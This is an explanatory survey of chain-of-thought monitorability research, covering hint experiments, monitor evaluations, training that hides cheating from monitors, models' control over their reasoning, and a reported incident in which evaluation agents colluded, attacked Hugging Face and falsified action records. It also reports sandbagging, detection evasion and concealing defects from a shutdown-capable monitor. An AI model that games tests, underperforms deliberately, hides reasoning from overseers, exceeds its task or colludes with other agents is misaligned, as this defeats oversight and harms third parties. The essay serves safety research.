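*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that some reasoning has to pass through the text because of how transformers work. Nearly all leading language models are transformers. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use results computed for earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them. To use a result in the bottom layer again, the model has to write it as a token and read it back.

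The number of layers in a network limits how many dependent steps it can complete before writing a token. If a model has 40 layers and each can do one step of an argument, it can complete at most 40 dependent steps before it has to write something, however long the prompt is. A 200-step argument takes at least five passes through the layers, with at least four tokens written in between, so the chain of thought serves as working memory.

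Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing first and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way when they reason. Together, these points suggest that when a task is hard enough, a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning, and people can usually understand it. If the worst things a model could do, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, require long planning, a monitor would have a good chance of finding some of the plan.

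A model may also write down reasoning that it could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Monitors can still catch misbehaviour in this reasoning, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful part without writing it down.

Even for hard tasks, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the incriminating part might stay inside the network. Tokens could also acquire meanings that human readers don't recognize, and some serious harms may require little reasoning. New architectures could let models reason for longer without writing anything.

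The argument limits the length of unwritten reasoning, but not its subject. Detecting the word "tender" in a letter and raising a number takes only a few steps. So the dam predictor might need a page of text to combine the rain records with the inspection logs, and still take the contract into account without mentioning it.

### Computation or rationalisation

A chain of thought is computation if the model uses it to reach the answer, and rationalisation if the model has already settled on the answer internally before writing a justification. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) expect rationalisation mainly on easy tasks. They therefore examined only difficult questions that models had answered correctly, taking a correct answer as a sign that the necessary reasoning had happened somewhere.

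The researchers had another language model grade each text from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. To check the grader, the researchers damaged good texts. Encoding a text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered its legibility score, and deleting an important step lowered its coverage score.

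On difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, all five models they tested scored close to the maximum:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The models lost marks for faults such as circular arguments, occasional switches into Chinese by DeepSeek-R1, and answers from GPT-OSS that its reasoning never supported. The scores are good evidence that the models weren't writing gibberish or skipping most of the argument. They don't show that the models used the steps they wrote, since a complete argument gets full marks even if the model added it after reaching its answer. Emmons and colleagues say their measures concern models' default behaviour and can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

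Grading only correct answers also removes many of the cases that matter for detecting hidden goals. If the dam predictor raised its forecast to 0.12 in a renewal year, the forecast would be wrong, so its reasoning would never reach the grader.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Hint experiments test more directly whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model chooses D much more often with the hint than without it, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The researchers then check how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

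*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a well-known version of this test. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) repeated the test on newer models and found the same kind of failure. The models acknowledged hints less often than the hints must have influenced them.

The result depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) includes a rough count of how often words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "grader", appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer:

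| Model | In the reasoning | In the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned about the hint, so access to the reasoning makes a large difference. But a keyword count also includes texts that repeat the hint without using it, and texts that repeat it without stating that it determined the answer. The high percentages in the middle column therefore overstate how often a reader could tell why the model chose its answer.

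Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so rationalisation is a natural explanation when a model doesn't mention the hint, but it may not explain every case. On some questions, two of the smaller models that Bürger and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, gave the hinted answer after reasoning but almost never when they had to answer immediately. They hadn't settled on the hinted answer to those questions beforehand, yet they still acknowledged the hint too rarely.

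### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents the broadest set of tests. It has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Each evaluation tests whether a monitor, another language model, can correctly predict some property of a model's behaviour.

Monitorability in this sense depends on the monitor as well as the text. An honest chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The text also doesn't have to record the whole computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the calculation.

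The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to recognise its influence. In one, the researchers add a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Physicists listed three ways to solve it, all of which use special relativity.
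- Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently. For example, if a model passes all the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor that gets 99 percent of each right scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, however common the behaviour is. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, even if 90 percent of the cases are positive and it is therefore right 90 percent of the time. Flagging half the cases at random gives 0.25.

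Intervention tests need an extra step because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose the dam predictor forecasts 0.10 or more in 80 percent of runs when the contract is up for renewal, and in 20 percent when it isn't but the documents are otherwise identical (these numbers are invented). The contract must then account for at least 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent, of the high forecasts in the renewal runs. A good monitor should attribute at least that many to the contract. If the monitor attributes only 30 percent to it, its score for positive cases is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. Negative cases have two rates, one for the runs without a renewal and one for the renewal runs with low forecasts. If both are 0.9, the final score is 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.36.

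Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did far better than those that saw only the actions and answers, whether the model had reasoned briefly or at length. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, so developers can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computation.

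Follow-up questions also helped the monitor. The researchers asked models, for example, whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, then gave the monitor the new reasoning. Giving it only the model's reply helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

The failures were concentrated in a few tests. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on Scruples, a test in which models judge who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and tend to side with the user. In another test, models lacked the tools or information needed for a task. Some claimed to have completed it anyway, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Both results fit the necessity argument, because a model needs very little thought to agree with someone or make a false claim.

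All the monitors were OpenAI models, which might have been better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. Small effects are also hard to score. If a hint has no real effect, chance will make it look effective in about half the estimates, so Guan and colleagues later used 60 percent of the samples to decide whether an effect was real and the rest to calculate the score. They released most of the tests for other developers to use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an openly available model of similar size, on the process tests and on one test with encoded hints.

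In the intervention tests, the monitor receives a description of the change in the prompt and only has to decide whether the change mattered. A monitor at the dam that had to think of the contract for itself would probably score lower.

### When necessary reasoning leaves out its causes

Bürger and colleagues tested whether monitoring becomes reliable once a model really needs its chain of thought. They argue that "necessary" covers several situations, which they arrange as levels. Each level includes the requirements of those before it. Applied to the dam predictor and its use of the contract, they are:

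- **Level 0:** The model may be able to give its forecast without writing anything.
- **Level 1:** The model needs text to reach the forecast, but not to take the contract into account. It might write out a calculation from the rain and the gate, then raise the result at the end.
- **Level 2:** The contract's influence can't be separated from the written reasoning. The model might judge each sign of wear slightly more pessimistically in renewal years as it writes.
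- **Level 3.*m*:** The model has to spend at least *m* consecutive passes through the network mainly on the contract, perhaps to plan how to get repairs ordered before an inspector examines the gate.

Korbak and colleagues' argument is strongest at Level 3, where the suspicious part of the task is long and difficult. Bürger and colleagues looked for failures at the lower levels, using four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models with up to 31 billion parameters. The models had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, choose among 48 diseases from a medical interview, or guess an Olympic athlete's sport from facts such as height and country.

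For each case, the researchers first made the model answer immediately, and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the probability of the correct answer was below 1 percent. Next, they removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct answer with and without that fact. In the full procedure, they sampled 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a prompt, using half to select facts with a large enough effect and half to measure the result.

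This gives a minimum rate of influence, as in OpenAI's intervention tests. For example, if removing the patient's sex lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 50 to 40 percent, sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the original correct diagnoses. Another language model then read the reasoning and recorded whether it used the fact, only mentioned it or left it out. Repeating the patient's sex in a summary of the case didn't count as acknowledging its influence. The researchers checked 498 of these labels by hand and agreed with 93 to 95 percent of them on each dataset.

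For Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary. The item "query on thyroxine", which concerns a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. On the disease task, it also mentioned the effects of age and sex much too rarely. Rationalisation can't explain these results, because the model needed its reasoning to reach the answers.

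A further experiment tested whether the patient's sex had influenced the answer at the end, which would be Level 1. The researchers took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing. They then put the patient's sex back into the prompt, left the reasoning text and the network's internal state from it unchanged, and asked for the answer. The effect was only about 7 percent as large as when the model had known the patient's sex from the start, and about 14 percent as large for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which places these failures at Level 2.

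The experiments don't show how this happened. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a fact might bias many small judgements, or that the model might use it without mentioning it, as when it applies different normal ranges to men's and women's laboratory values. The model could also reason about the fact internally and leave that reasoning out of the text.

A patient's sex can be a legitimate reason for a diagnosis, so none of this is misbehaviour, and the models had no apparent reason to conceal it. The method also can't show that a fact had no influence, so a model would get a perfect score if its reasoning listed every fact as an influence. A fact that often changes close decisions may not be important enough to belong in a good explanation. Still, someone who read the reasoning to learn why the model reached a diagnosis would have missed a cause that changed many of the answers.

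Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when *m* is large enough. In earlier experiments by Emmons and others, where models had to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for, monitors caught nearly everything. The new results therefore narrow the necessity argument more than they refute it. Someone reading a model's reasoning can hope to find a goal that requires long planning, but a bias that only slightly shifts the model's judgements may leave no recognisable trace.

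### Answering from the text alone

Developers can also remove the model's access to the question before it answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought. It then loses access to the question and has to answer from the chain of thought alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the chain of thought. This method is the closest existing match to a strict causal bottleneck that uses ordinary language throughout, since the solver-based systems described earlier require a formal translation of the question.

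The training rewards texts that make the correct answer more likely:

reward = ln *P*(answer | text) − ln *P*₀(answer | baseline text).

The second term in the reward is a baseline, the log probability that an untrained copy of the model assigns to the correct answer after reading its own text about the same question. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with the new text and 0.2 with the baseline text, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's style, which discourages secret codes. The texts were also short, with limits between 50 and 150 tokens on these tasks.

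Viteri and colleagues compared this with otherwise identical training in which the model could still see the question when it answered. They report these accuracies, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
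| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Short arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks, but by 13 percentage points on exam questions. It also changed what the model wrote. Before training, the model listed all the numbers in an addition problem and wrote a wrong total. Afterwards, it added the numbers one at a time, so a reader could check every step.

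To test whether the answers depended on the text, the researchers deleted words, replaced characters or cut off part of it. On the science questions, this reduced the text-only model's accuracy by 25 percentage points more than that of the model that could see the question. The difference was about 11 points on the arithmetic stories and about 5 on the school maths problems. On the addition task, the two models were about equally sensitive, probably because every digit mattered to both.

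The data-processing inequality applies to this design because the model can't see the question when it answers. But Markovian training doesn't guarantee an honest extractor, a fixed executor or words used with their ordinary meanings. The same network learns to write the text and interpret it at the same time. In the concept bottleneck experiments, this kind of joint training produced the most leakage. A model could learn to write "the gate appears worn" in renewal years and "the gate seems worn" in others, then use the choice of verb as a signal.

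Viteri and colleagues tested for private codes by giving the texts to other models. As training went on, the texts also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that probably couldn't decode anything elaborate. This is good evidence that most of the useful content was in ordinary language, but it doesn't rule out a small additional signal, such as one carried by the choice of verb.

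Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text contains enough to produce the answer. They don't claim that it describes how the network reached that answer, since a model might solve the problem while reading the question and then write a sound argument for its solution. They consider this unlikely because of the penalty and the length limits.

The failures at Level 2 could persist under this method, because the influence is already in the text. Suppose the dam predictor wrote its page with the contract in mind, and so judged the gate's wear a little more harshly. It could then make its forecast from the page alone, with every step open to inspection, and still never mention the contract. An analyst could detect the contract's influence by having the predictor write many pages with the contract's status changed and comparing the forecasts. But as Bürger and colleagues point out, this comparison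 reveals an influence on the texts as a group and can't establish whether any particular text was affected. The operator, who reads one page a year, couldn't tell from that page whether the contract had influenced it.

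## Does written reasoning stay revealing under training and in use?

Suppose the dam predictor writes out its reasoning, and its developers notice that it sometimes mentions the contractor's contract before giving a high forecast. They add a penalty to its training for every such mention that a monitor finds. Suppose also that a flaw in the existing rewards gives the predictor 1 point for getting repairs ordered in a renewal year, and that the penalty is 2 points (these numbers are invented):

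| What the predictor does in a renewal year | Reward for repairs | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an honest forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the forecast and mentions the contract | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Raises the forecast without mentioning the contract | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes open bias the worst option, but the predictor now does best by staying biased and not mentioning the contract. The monitor's alarms stop whether training has made the predictor honest or only taught it to omit the contract, so the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence of honesty than it was before the penalty.

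Training a model directly against a monitor can teach it to keep its undesirable behaviour while making that behaviour harder to recognise in the chain of thought. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported this effect in reasoning models in 2025, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues summarise it in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026).

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to write short programs that passed the tests it could see without setting off a monitor. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. In one version of the trained model, 86.3 percent of the programs were cheats. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of these cheats and wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of the other programs, so an alarm had become slight evidence that a program was not a cheat. The researchers selected this version because it concealed its cheating, so the figures show how bad the problem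 can get, but not how often it arises.

Written reasoning can become less revealing under training. One explanation is that the model learns to write a chain of thought because it helps produce highly rewarded outputs. A monitor later uses the same text for a different purpose, and nothing in ordinary training preserves details that only the monitor needs. Rewarding short reasoning can therefore remove useful evidence even if nobody penalises suspicious thoughts.

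### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. Graders, the language models whose scores feed into the rewards, should therefore evaluate a model's actions and answers without access to its chain of thought.

Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reported that graders had seen the reasoning during a limited amount of training that affected released models. OpenAI corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. The nonprofit Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

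Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the most direct pressure to disguise it. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and others in which rewards based on outputs alone made reasoning less revealing, and the effect carried over to unfamiliar tasks. They also cite an experiment without rewards, in which Haskins and others trained a customer-support model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, and then on documents describing a monitor that could get it shut down. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the procedure, the model denied a real defect in 55.6 percent of cases, and the monitor flagged only 39.5 percent of those denials as deceptive.

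### How much control do models have over their reasoning?

To hide something from a monitor, a model would need some control over what it writes while reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models for this ability. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine questions from established benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

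The scores ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also helped, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced that control. One small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, lost more than 90% of its control score during training. On this evidence, developers could hope that training models to reason better would also make their reasoning harder to fake.

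OpenAI acknowledged that following instructions is only a stand-in for the ability that matters, keeping an unwanted goal out of the written reasoning. It also said nobody knew why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It therefore proposed the test as an early warning and began reporting results for each new frontier model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives cause for concern because the company's new model controls its chain of thought much better than two earlier models. The comparison uses only chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because longer reasoning is harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7 percent of these, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent, and Astra in 60.9 percent. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's had decreased.

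OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the change. It is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, so its policy of keeping graders away from the reasoning apparently didn't prevent the change. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture weren't responsible. The increase accompanied a greater ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning, but OpenAI reports this only as a correlation.

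### Why Astra is harder to monitor

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, OpenAI states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test conditions matter because the model was told to avoid detection in only some of the tests.

Even in the ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged Astra to evade anything, monitors that read only its reasoning did worse than they had with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed in comparisons of longer texts but remained in two sets of tests. In one, a patient's own opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues had found similar omissions in much smaller models.

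Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

In the adversarial tests, researchers told Astra to avoid detection, and it sometimes did, including when it deliberately underperformed on an evaluation. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the decline in the ordinary tests occurred without such instructions.

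OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. This fits the argument that transformers have to write down long chains of dependent steps. However, the range of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought may be about ten times as long as before, measured by how long they take people.

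Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It now says that if monitorability keeps declining in future generations, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has committed not to accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity.

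New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped transformers, which can send information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

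### Training reasoning to be more revealing

Anwar and colleagues tested whether training could also make reasoning more informative, without telling the model what the monitor was looking for. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The researchers then calculate how likely each output is after its own chain of thought and after the others:

reward = [ln *P*(output | prompt, own chain) − ln (average *P*(output | prompt, each chain))] / length of output.

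Suppose the dam predictor writes four pages from the same documents. After one page it orders repairs, which we treat here as a single token. The probability of that output is 0.8 after its own page and 0.2 after each of the other three, an average of 0.35. The reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four pages, the reward would be zero, because reading the page would not help predict the output.

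On average, this reward estimates how much information the chain of thought gives about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. Two additions make it safer to use. A cap on the reward focuses training on the less informative texts instead of improving the best ones. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code.

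The researchers applied this to the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests:

| Version | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and penalty for change | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both parts of the method, undetected cheats fell from about 85 percent of all programs to about 17 percent. Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the model writing different reasoning. Given that same reasoning, the old version would also have written correct code. The method therefore changed what the model did as well as what it revealed, which is welcome here but makes it harder to say how much more honest the reasoning became.

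In the customer-support experiment, denials of real defects fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of those that remained. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered its ratings for clarity and completeness. Further training with their method recovered 56 percent of this loss on one set of science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On a mathematics test, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss.

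The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three safety benchmarks, it improved monitors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) by 3 to 11 percentage points. The evidence that it gave the written steps more influence on the answer was weaker. On one set of moral dilemmas, the share of texts with at least one influential step rose from 24 to 32 percent, but the margins of error overlapped and the texts were about twice as long as before.

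Anwar and colleagues say the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. That seems generous, given the mathematics result and a monitor that still misses 63 percent of the cheats. They tested the method on models with deliberately induced problems, and haven't shown that the gains survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor. They also say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

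The reward can also fail to expose hidden goals, because it compares texts written for the same prompt, and the contract's status is the same in all of them. A page that gives a worn gate as the cause and concludes with 0.12 predicts the forecast perfectly, so it can earn the full reward without mentioning the contract. A monitor reading that page would know what the predictor was about to forecast but not the reason for it.

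### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

An incident in July 2026 showed what written reasoning can reveal outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into programs using a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

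METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were thinking, as far as their writing showed it. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. They had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits:

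| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
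| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, although their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted to steal answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The written reasoning therefore helped investigators separate the agents' purpose from their false belief, which would have been hard to do from behaviour alone.

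The agents also often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified records of their actions, apparently always in small tests. Yet they showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why. It suggests that the agents may not have cared who read their reasoning because OpenAI doesn't train on it, but it also mentions other explanations.

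Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and METR couldn't rule out subtler deception that its searches had missed. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification in the table carefully.

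The agents' reasoning showed what they wanted more clearly than how they came to want it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) says OpenAI's own report found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. OpenAI's report also says the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible (quoted in Reece, 2026). Outsiders can't easily compare these explanations with the agents' own words because, as the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains, the report includes almost none of them.

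Even if investigators can understand an agent's reasoning after an attack, monitors may not be able to use it to stop the attack in time. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is very different from raising useful alarms across millions of them. For example, the 3.9 percent false alarm rate in the programming experiment would produce 39,000 alarms for every million innocent transcripts. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses for released products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Since the attack, it has put more computing power into monitoring chains of thought, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also watches agents' tools and actions more closely.

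Later tests of Astra were similarly hard to interpret. AISI found that in simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often reasoned about the limits of its assignment before going beyond them. Its reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. AISI couldn't yet tell whether this had influenced Astra's decision to continue, so it couldn't say whether Astra would act the same way in the real world.

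### Training the part that writes a causal model

If developers trained an extractor on a goal detector's verdicts, it would face the same incentive as the predictor in the first table. Suppose auditors flag every dam model that lists the contract's status, and training penalises the extractor for each flag. The extractor could stop the flags by becoming honest, or by dropping the contract from the list and writing 0.3 instead of 0.1 for a gate fault in renewal years. The Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training excludes rewards for the effects of released forecasts, but developers would need a separate rule against penalising suspicious explanations.

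The detector remains more useful if developers use it only to decide whether to release a system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a biased extractor, and that the detector catches 90 of these without flagging any honest ones. Of the 910 extractors that pass, 10 are biased, so discarding the flagged ones reduces the share of biased extractors from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. The benefit could disappear if developers responded to each flag by changing the training method, because they might stop at a method whose biased extractors the detector misses. A second detector that developers didn't use to guide those changes could reveal the problem.

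Developers also need to measure readability throughout training, because a test early in Astra's reinforcement learning would have underestimated how much control the finished model had over its reasoning. For an extractor, they could save versions at regular intervals and measure leakage in each one, as well as how well auditors find goals planted by researchers. They should compare causal models with similar numbers of variables, as OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Otherwise, a shorter list of variables could be mistaken for a change in honesty. Rewarding short lists would also be risky, because it favours merged variables such as "gate defect".

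A version of the controllability test could also provide an early warning here. Researchers might ask the extractor to use only variables whose names begin with a vowel while keeping its forecasts the same. An extractor that became much better at such tasks would be better able to control what its causal model showed, even if it had not yet misused that ability.

Good results might not last as systems become more capable. The highest controllability score in OpenAI's first study was 15.4 percent, and Astra scored far higher within the year. A fixed, public executor would do the same arithmetic however capable the extractor became, but developers would have to retest the extractor's variables and numbers for each new version.

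### Checking the model against the world

People can run an explicit causal model and compare its claims with what happens, which they can't do with written reasoning. For example, if an extractor writes that a gate has a 0.3 chance of being faulty, engineers can inspect the gate. But investigators have no independent record of an agent's purpose to check its written claim that it wants to help its peers.

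A language model can leave the contract out of its written reasoning and still give any forecast. In a causal bottleneck, an extractor that leaves out the contract can only skew the forecast by putting a false number or arrow in the causal model, which records from similar dams could expose.

Training pressure on a causal model can be useful when it rewards the extractor for fault probabilities that match the inspections, because this pushes the extractor towards the truth. Rewarding it for avoiding an auditor's suspicion only trains it to appear unbiased. An extractor trained with both rewards might become accurate about everything people can inspect and move its bias to something they can't measure, such as the confidence of a bank's customers.
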